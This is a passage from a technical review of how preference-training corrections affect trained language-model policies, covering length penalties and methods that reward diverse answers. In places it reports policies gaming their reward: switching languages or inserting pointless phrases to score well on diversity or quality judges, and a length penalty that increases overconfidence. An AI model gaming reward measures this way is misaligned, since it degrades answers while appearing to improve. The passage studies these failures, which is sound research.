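| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model became less accurate and more confident. Training without the penalty had barely changed either measure, so the penalty was responsible. MMLU accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who tested only with multiple-choice questions would have missed the damage.

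Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to score unhedged text higher. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence of harm. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that 0.19 increase came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. The penalty may have been too strong. The accuracy estimate is also imprecise (95% interval 0.29 to 0.52), and the experiment used only one small policy and one reward model.

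Length can also be linked to flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts describing a personal conflict. Other Reddit users had judged the writers of these posts to be at fault. Answers that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore make flattery more common, although policies trained with the penalty showed no significant increase in flattery.

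### Why a fixed test set can't settle the question

Suppose a developer scores a fixed set of answers with the corrected reward model and finds that length no longer affects the scores. The developer still can't tell from this test which answers a policy will write after training, because that also depends on the reference policy.

The optimal policy reweights answers that the reference policy already gives. Removing a bonus for length will therefore also make caution or accuracy rarer if those traits are more common in the reference policy's long answers than in its short ones.

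Lamparth and colleagues prove the point with an artificial example. The original reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes length. Every case uses the same test set, reward model and correction, and only the reference policy differs. Even a test that used the true quality of every answer in the set would therefore give the same result each time.

The table uses their formula with β = 1 and gives each feature in standard deviations. It reverses one sign from their example so that confidence rises, as it did with the length penalty.

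| Correlation of length with confidence in the reference policy | Correlation of length with quality in the reference policy | Change in confidence after the correction | Change in quality after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Length falls by one standard deviation in every row, so the correction always appears to work when judged by length alone. But it fully succeeds only in the top row. In the second row, quality improves but confidence also rises. In the third, confidence rises in place of length, and quality falls. In the last, the correction removes something useful without increasing another surface feature.

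Lamparth and colleagues use "substitution" to mean any change in another surface feature when quality doesn't improve. This is broader than the everyday meaning because it includes a fall in a feature that the original reward had inflated.

The proof also depends on the test answers coming from a different source than the reference policy. If they are samples from the reference policy and β is known, a developer can estimate the trained policy's behaviour by weighting each answer by exp(r/β). The estimate is unreliable when β is small. At β = 0.1, an answer that scores one point more than another counts about 22,000 times as much, so a few samples can determine the result.

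Fixed tests still have some use despite the proof. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which Wen and colleagues trained policies against ten reward models of varying accuracy. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well the policies did under PPO. A correlation of that size can help a developer choose between reward models, but it can't confirm that a particular correction worked.

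Comparing samples from policies trained with and without the correction shows how quality and each of the other features changed. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are enough to identify the outcome, which follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. In practice, developers still need a trustworthy measure of quality, and they can detect substitution only in the features they measure.

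Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference training, and none reported enough to confirm a clean success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. For two of those five, the drop appeared only in Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another 12 reported better trained policies but did not measure a stated set of other features. The remaining 13 did not measure how the correction changed the quality of a trained policy. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence. These gaps in the evidence don't mean that all 30 methods failed.

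### Gains in trained policies

Most of the evidence that these corrections can help comes from policies whose answers got better as well as shorter. *ODIN* plots GPT-4's ratings against answer length for many training runs. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best policies trained with ODIN scored higher than the best trained with an ordinary reward model, even though the ordinary runs had more tuning and could use length penalties.

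Eight students also compared answers from policies with similar average lengths, using 60 prompts for each comparison. They preferred the ODIN policies at all three lengths tested, and more strongly at the longer lengths. Because the average lengths were similar, this result is hard to attribute to a taste for brevity, although the instructions did ask the students to value brevity.

Liu and colleagues compared ODIN with RRM on data whose largest source was UltraFeedback, so many of the labels came from GPT-4. They used each reward model to label pairs of answers from Gemma-2-9b-it and then trained that model with DPO.

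| Reward model | Average answer length in characters | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length | MT-Bench score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,416 | 41.1% | 33.5% | 7.27 |
| ODIN | 1,559 | 37.1% | 48.3% | 8.39 |
| RRM | 1,723 | 43.3% | 52.5% | 8.31 |

The uncorrected win rate is the most persuasive figure for RRM because AlpacaEval's judge tends to favour long answers, yet the RRM policy won more often with answers that were 29% shorter. ODIN's win rate improved only after the correction for length, but ODIN had the highest score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations.

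These tests include no results for bold text, stated confidence or flattery. The benchmark judges are language models, which often favour formatting, and the correction on AlpacaEval 2 accounts only for length. If the policies used more bold text in place of length, that could explain some of the gain. This problem affects the students' ratings less, though people also like formatting.

The critics also found some gains in their own tests. Lamparth and colleagues retested a method that some of them had developed earlier, which finds a direction in the reward model's internal representation that corresponds to a feature and removes that direction. Quality improved with four of the five reward models. A correction with side effects can still be worthwhile if the improvement in quality outweighs the harm.

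### How to check a correction

The following procedure combines Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations with the problems described above. It uses the removal of a list bonus as its example.

1. **List the features that might change.** Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, stated confidence and flattery. For a list correction, the developer should add headings, bold text and tables, because a policy could use any of them to give the same impression of order.

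2. **Keep the scale of the reward the same.** A correction often shrinks the spread of scores, which has the same effect as raising β, so formatting may decline only because the policy moves less. Rescaling the corrected scores to their original standard deviation removes this effect.

3. **Train policies with both rewards.** The original and corrected rewards should have the same starting model, prompts and number of steps, with several random seeds each. Choosing the best of several answers is a cheaper first test, but it can't show what happens when the policy begins to write new kinds of answer. Four seeds gave Lamparth and colleagues an accuracy interval 23 points wide, so a small change may need many more.

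4. **Compare answers to the same prompt.** The developer should check whether the corrected reward still favours the version with more list items within each prompt. A pooled correlation near zero is not enough.

5. **Measure quality independently.** Human ratings or an answer key are better than a judge that resembles the reward model. The test should include questions that the model answers in its own words, since multiple-choice accuracy did not reveal the harm from the length penalty.

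6. **Try weaker corrections.** If quality falls, the developer can remove a quarter, half and three-quarters of the list bonus. An improvement at any of these strengths means that the full correction was too strong. If none of them helps, lists were probably carrying information about quality, and the developer needs a way to distinguish useful lists from unnecessary ones.

7. **Repeat the test elsewhere.** A second starting model from another family may combine lists, length and quality differently. If the developer estimated the bonus from an LLM judge's labels, estimating it again from human labels may give a different correction.

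8. **Sample several answers to each prompt.** If the starting model used lists 27% of the time where prose would be equally good, a policy trained on the corrected reward should stay near that figure. A fall to zero would mean that the correction had made the format more uniform, even if the average quality had improved.

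## Training objectives that reward variety

A policy can collapse even when its reward doesn't depend on length, lists or any other surface feature, because the reward scores each answer separately and variety is a property of a set of answers. Several newer methods therefore reward answers partly for differing from the policy's other answers, or change the penalty that controls how far the policy can concentrate on a few answers.

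### Three equally good answers

Suppose a policy gives three equally good answers to a prompt 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, and each earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is 1 whatever the mix, so maximising it does nothing to restore the rarer answers. GRPO would make no update, because every answer scores the group's average.

The mix gets worse once the policy also gives some wrong answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* uses a simple model in which each answer has one adjustable number, z, and a probability proportional to e^z. Following the gradient of expected reward changes the z of answer i at the rate

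p_i (r_i − r̄),

where p_i is the answer's probability, r_i its reward and r̄ the policy's average reward. Suppose half the policy's answers are now wrong and earn 0, while the three good answers share the other half in the same proportions as before. The average reward is 0.5, so the good answers' numbers rise at rates of 0.225, 0.0225 and 0.0025. The most common answer gains fastest only because it is already common. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1% of the total, the three good answers make up 98.8%, 1.1% and 0.1% of the correct ones.

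The paper's formula doesn't support its claim that collapse is inevitable even when all rewards are equal. In that case, r_i − r̄ is zero for every answer, so the formula produces no change. Equal rewards are rare in real training, though, because it nearly always includes some worse answers.

### Preferring rare good answers

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss and changes only how the preference pairs are chosen. Its method, DivPO, samples a pool of answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. It then takes the rarest of the answers near the top of the score range as the preferred answer and the most common of those near the bottom as the rejected one.

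A threshold, ρ, sets the size of both groups. If the scores run from 4 to 9 and ρ is 20%, an answer must score at least 8 to be preferred and at most 5 to be rejected. At ρ = 0, the method is ordinary best-against-worst DPO. Rarity can be measured by low probability under the model, by unusual words, or by having a language model pick the most different answer.

In the first test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and a job. A program checked that the output had the right format, and the ArmoRM reward model scored its quality. Before further training, the model chose the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. The table gives the number of different names, cities and jobs as an average share of the valid outputs.

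| Model | Different attributes | Valid outputs | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% | 0.139 |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

DivPO's outputs had more than six times as many different attributes as DPO's, with no loss of quality on this measure. The untrained model's 24.1% overstates its variety, because it comes from fewer than half as many valid outputs, and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats.

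Every valid output had the same reward here, so DivPO drew the preferred and rejected answers from the same group. In the three-answer example, it would always prefer the 1% answer to the 90% answer. DPO has no finite optimum for labels that always agree, so a fixed set of such pairs could eventually make the rare answer dominant. Online DivPO remeasures rarity as the policy changes, which may be one reason it produced more variety than the offline version (54.1% against 45.0%).

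When answers differed in quality, more variety came with lower quality scores. For lists of five words that might appear in a story, DivPO at ρ = 30% gave 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, with an ArmoRM score 6.4% lower. When the untrained model expanded the lists into paragraphs, the stories from DivPO's lists had 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's and scored 2% lower. At ρ = 50%, the stories were even more varied but scored below those from the untrained model's own lists.

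### Multiplying quality by difference

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put the comparison into the reward for online training. Their method, DARLING, uses

r(x, y_i) × D(y_i),

where r is the usual quality reward and D is the share of the other answers in the group that differ in meaning from y_i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A classifier trained on human-annotated pairs decides whether two answers mean the same. If nine of ten answers make the same joke, each of the nine has a D of 1/9 before rescaling, and the odd one out has a D of 1.

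Li and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with the Athene-RM-8B reward model supplying r. GPT-4o judged quality on AlpacaEval 2. NoveltyBench, a test of repeated sampling, counted how many of a model's answers were distinct. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
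| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without rescaling by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DARLING also omits division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step in GRPO that magnifies small and unreliable differences. The third row shows that this change alone accounts for more than half of DARLING's lead over GRPO in quality, but almost none of its lead in variety. The variety result is weakened because NoveltyBench's classifier was trained on the same human-annotated pairs as DARLING's, so the policy was trained against a measure close to the one used to test it.

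The mathematics results avoid some of these problems because a program checked the answers. With Qwen3-4B-Base on four competition benchmarks, accuracy on a single attempt was 26.9% with DARLING and 23.4% with GRPO. The chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts was 61.0% with DARLING and 53.4% with GRPO. A wider range of approaches would explain the gain over 128 attempts, though higher accuracy per attempt also contributes to it.

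Multiplying quality by the diversity score D can also reward the wrong answer. A common answer with a quality of 1 and a D of 1/9 receives a reward of 0.11, while a rare answer with a quality of 0.3 and a D of 1 receives 0.3. Training therefore favours the rare answer, and the policy learns to write worse answers until the good one has become less common.

### Dividing the reward by frequency

Inverse probability scaling, the remedy in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse*, replaces the reward r with r/p, where p is the probability of the outcome. In the example with three equally good answers, the rewards become 1.11, 11.1 and 100. Each answer's z then changes at the rate

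r_i − p_i Σ r_k,

where the sum covers all the answers. The rates are −1.7, +0.73 and +0.97, so the common answer declines and the other two grow until each has a probability of one third. MARA's adjusted reward has the same aim, but it uses probabilities under the reference policy.

In practice p is unknown, so the method estimates it from the outcome's frequency in a group of samples. In a group of 16, the 1% answer is missing 85% of the time and gets no boost. When it appears once, its estimated probability is one sixteenth, so its reward is multiplied by 16. The method sets a floor on the estimated probability to keep such multipliers from destabilising training. With a floor of 0.2, no multiplier exceeds 5, and the method treats a 19% outcome and a 1% outcome alike.

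The main test used HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions. A program gave each of Gemma-3 4B's solutions a reward of 1 or 0. Recovery is the share of all valid solutions that repeated sampling found.

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs consistent with the data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures consistent with a top view | 31.6% | 90.0% |
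| Logical expressions consistent with the data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, and the scoring didn't use a language model. But recovery doesn't measure how many samples were valid, so a user who wanted one solution couldn't use it to choose a model. Recovery also varied with group size. On the causal puzzles with a floor of 0.2, it was 43.9% with groups of 16, 25.6% with groups of 32, and 42.2% with groups of 64.

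In a test on molecule design, the method found 7,371 different molecules above a quality threshold, while an established method found 5,695. At a stricter threshold, the counts were 1,580 and 418, so the method's advantage was not limited to molecules that barely passed the first threshold.

The method is harder to apply to a judge's scores because it makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. This is harmless when every wrong answer gets 0, but if one good answer scores 8 out of 10 and twenty poor ones score 4, the poor ones make up 91% of the output. Scores from Bradley–Terry reward models are even less suitable. Adding 100 to all of them wouldn't change the preferences the model predicts, but it would make the good and poor answers almost equally likely in the output. Like replay, the method also needs a rule for deciding when two outputs are the same outcome.

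### One policy with several roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which gives one policy several modes. During training, the policy answers each prompt in six roles, each assigned by an instruction before the prompt, such as "You are role 1". The instructions don't describe personalities, so the policy has to learn how the roles should differ. Without a role, the policy answers as usual, which suits questions with one right answer.

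The reward for answer i is

λ_q q_i + λ_d g_i d_i − penalties.

Here q_i is a quality reward based on the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model, d_i is the distance in meaning to the most similar of the other five answers, and λ_q and λ_d are weights. The gate g_i is 1 if the answer's quality score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a poor answer gets no reward for being unusual. The penalties are for excessive length, switching language and faulty formatting.

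The threshold equals the lowest score among five answers from the untrained model, plus α times the difference between their highest and average scores. If those five scored 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and α were 0.5, an answer scoring 3 would pass. The gate can therefore reward variety in answers that are worse than the untrained model's average.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning before the answer. Diversity is the average embedding distance across four sets of creative and scientific tasks, with the MoDA model using its roles. Accuracy is the average over seven standard tests, without roles. The last column is NoveltyBench's own quality score.

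| Model | Diversity | Accuracy | NoveltyBench quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning: untrained | 0.164 | 62.9% | 4.58 |
| DARLING | 0.229 | 62.7% | 4.00 |
| DivPO | 0.271 | 66.2% | 4.87 |
| MoDA | 0.419 | 73.2% | 5.47 |
| With reasoning: untrained | 0.174 | 75.8% | 4.90 |
| DivPO | 0.218 | 71.7% | 5.06 |
| MoDA | 0.695 | 76.8% | 3.39 |

Without reasoning, MoDA improved the results in every column. With reasoning, diversity quadrupled, but the quality of the varied answers fell by almost a third. This loss doesn't appear in the accuracy column because the accuracy tests used the model's ordinary mode.

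DARLING did much worse here than in its own paper, and its accuracy fell to 57.9% with a different mix of training prompts. Reruns by rivals are rarely as well tuned as the original, but this one suggests that DARLING's gains depend on the setup.

Training mattered more than the role instructions. The untrained model produced much less variety with the same instructions, and MoDA's embedding distance was 77% higher. Training on the diversity reward alone produced the most variety, but accuracy fell sharply when the model used its roles.

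### Changing the penalty or adding a loss term

Soft preference learning, from *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, needs no measure of difference. It splits the KL penalty into the policy's entropy and its cross-entropy with the reference policy (the average improbability of its answers under that policy), and gives each its own weight:

E[r(x, y)] + αH(π) − βH(π, π_ref).

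When α equals β, this is the usual objective. A larger α spreads the policy out without pulling it closer to the reference policy. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives preference matching. The method also has an offline form, which replaces DPO's score difference with

α log(π(a|x)/π(b|x)) − β log(π_ref(a|x)/π_ref(b|x)).

The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref^(β/α) · exp(r/α). If α is twice β, equally good answers that the reference policy gives 90%, 9% and 1% of the time appear about 70%, 22% and 7% of the time. With the larger α, the policy also favors better answers less strongly. For two answers with equal probability under the reference policy and a reward gap of 1, the better one is about 22,000 times as likely at α = 0.1 and 148 times as likely at α = 0.2.

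In the chat experiment, Mistral-7B was trained on human preference labels. GPT-4o-mini and a separate reward model assessed quality, and GPT-4o-mini also rated some kinds of diversity. Quality fell as α rose, but more slowly than it did when the sampling temperature was raised for a model trained with ordinary DPO.

A second experiment used UltraFeedback's machine labels for training and math problems with known answers for testing. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school problems, with 128 attempts per problem, soft preference learning beat ordinary DPO by 10%, because repeated attempts help only if they differ.

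*Beyond Mode Collapse* adds a term to GRPO's loss, in a method called DMPO. (*Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs*, to give *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) a shorter name, uses the same abbreviation for a different method.) For a group of G answers, the added term is

(1/G) Σ (t_i − q_i)²,

where t_i is proportional to exp(r_i/α) and q_i to the exponential of the answer's average log probability per token. Both sum to 1 over the group. Answers with equal rewards have equal targets, so the term pushes the policy to make them equally likely.

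For long answers, averaging over tokens hides most of the imbalance. If two answers of 100 tokens each have the same reward but one is ten times as likely as the other, their average log probabilities differ by only 0.023. The more likely answer's q is only 2% higher, so the term barely corrects the imbalance.

The tests of DMPO used problems such as finding a short route through many cities, and a program compared each solution with a good reference solution. On text problems, solution quality rose from 40.1% of the reference with GRPO to 43.9% with DMPO, and the share of valid solutions rose from 83.4% to 85.3%. Average accuracy on mathematics rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. The paper presents the better solutions as evidence that the policy explored more, but its main results don't count different solutions. It also reports lower entropy with DMPO than with GRPO, so DMPO may have improved the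 search for good answers without making the final outputs more varied.

### Exploiting the measure of difference

A diversity measure is an automatic judge, and a policy can learn to score well on it without offering new ideas. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of differences in meaning, the policy for mathematics switched languages or added remarks about how hard the problem was. Its accuracy on a single attempt fell below that of a policy trained with GRPO.

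Embedding distance is harder to exploit, but *Forty Shades of Blue* still found that its language penalty was sometimes needed to keep quality from dropping. With another model, GLM-4-9B, the quality judge scored long answers higher, so the policy learned to add pointless opening phrases. Removing these phrases raised the NoveltyBench quality score from 2.7 to 3.3, still below the model's score of 4.1 before this training.

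Training can also improve the diversity measure it rewards more than it improves other measures. On one set of prompts without reasoning, MoDA raised embedding distance from 0.13 to 0.48, but a separate classifier's diversity score rose only from 0.40 to 0.47.

One of MoDA's examples shows why readers might disagree with the measure. When asked for a well-received book that often appears on best-of lists, the untrained model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles each named a different book, but four of the titles contained "Night" or "Midnight". One of these was *The Night Fire*, a crime novel that is a doubtful answer to the question.

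The quality scores may also reflect the training judge's biases. DivPO used ArmoRM both to reward stories during training and to assess them afterwards, and ArmoRM nearly always scores bold text higher in paired edits. DARLING and MoDA used different judges for training and testing, but the test judges were mostly other language models or reward models, which may have the same biases.

None of the main results comes from human ratings of the trained models' outputs, although people labelled some of the training data, including the pairs for DARLING's classifier and the preferences in the first soft preference learning experiment. The human ratings of jokes in *Verbalized Sampling* are closer to the evaluation these methods need, because they measured whether readers noticed a difference in variety.

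### How much quality to give up

A single quality score may not show which users a method helps. Suppose one model's answers all score 8, and another's five answers score 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. A user who asks once gets an 8 from the first model and an average of 7 from the second. A user who reads five answers and keeps the best gets a 9 from the second. The first model is the better choice for a factual question, but the second may well be better for naming a bakery.

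Comparing methods at one setting can mislead, because a developer can make almost any policy more varied by accepting worse answers. It is more useful to vary a setting such as ρ or α and see which method gives more variety at the same quality. DivPO, DARLING and soft preference learning all did well in these comparisons, although the doubts about their judges apply to these results too.

### Sampling and prompting without retraining

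The easiest remedy is to raise the temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely at every step. This damages long answers because the small chance of a bad word at each step adds up. Suppose a thousand nonsensical words share a probability of 0.1% at each step. At a temperature of 1.4 they share about 5%, so a 100-word answer would contain about five of them. In the soft preference learning experiments, a temperature of 1.4 produced strings of non-words in some stories. Raising the temperature also failed to fix Llama's repetitive personas, because quality fell sharply.

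Min-p, top-p and top-k sampling reduce the loss of quality at high temperatures by excluding the least likely words. Soft preference learning balanced quality and diversity better than adjusting temperature alone on all nine combinations of measures, but it beat every sampling method on only six. For some uses, a better sampling rule may therefore work as well as retraining.

Prompting can recover more variety, as *Verbalized Sampling* did by asking for several answers at once. String Seed of Thought has the model write a random string and use it to make its choices. In MoDA's tests with reasoning, this technique raised diversity from 0.174 to 0.230 and kept accuracy at 76.3%, but the NoveltyBench quality score fell from 4.90 to 0.46. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B named about 18 different shades, compared with 16 with random strings and 40 with MoDA.

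*Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) describes a method that changes a model's internal state as it generates text, to weaken self-reinforcing patterns. At a temperature of 0.7, the method raised the share of long texts that did not collapse from 8% to 56%. But the paper uses "mode collapse" to mean repetition within a single text, and reducing that repetition does not necessarily make a model's responses to different users more varied.

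These remedies leave the policy's learned preferences in place. In the earlier list example, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 wrote prose once in about 88,000 answers. Applying a temperature of 2 to whole answers would avoid the damage to individual words, but would raise that rate only to about 1 in 300. No temperature would make prose as common as equally good lists, because a higher temperature brings the odds closer to even without reversing the judge's preference. Users who want prose can ask for it, but only if they know it is missing.

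Retraining can change the preferences, but only for answers that the policy still produces. *Forty Shades of Blue* acknowledges that the starting model limits how varied MoDA's outputs can become. DivPO, DARLING and inverse probability scaling have the same limit. A developer who waits until a policy has collapsed may therefore need to return to an earlier version or add answers from another source.
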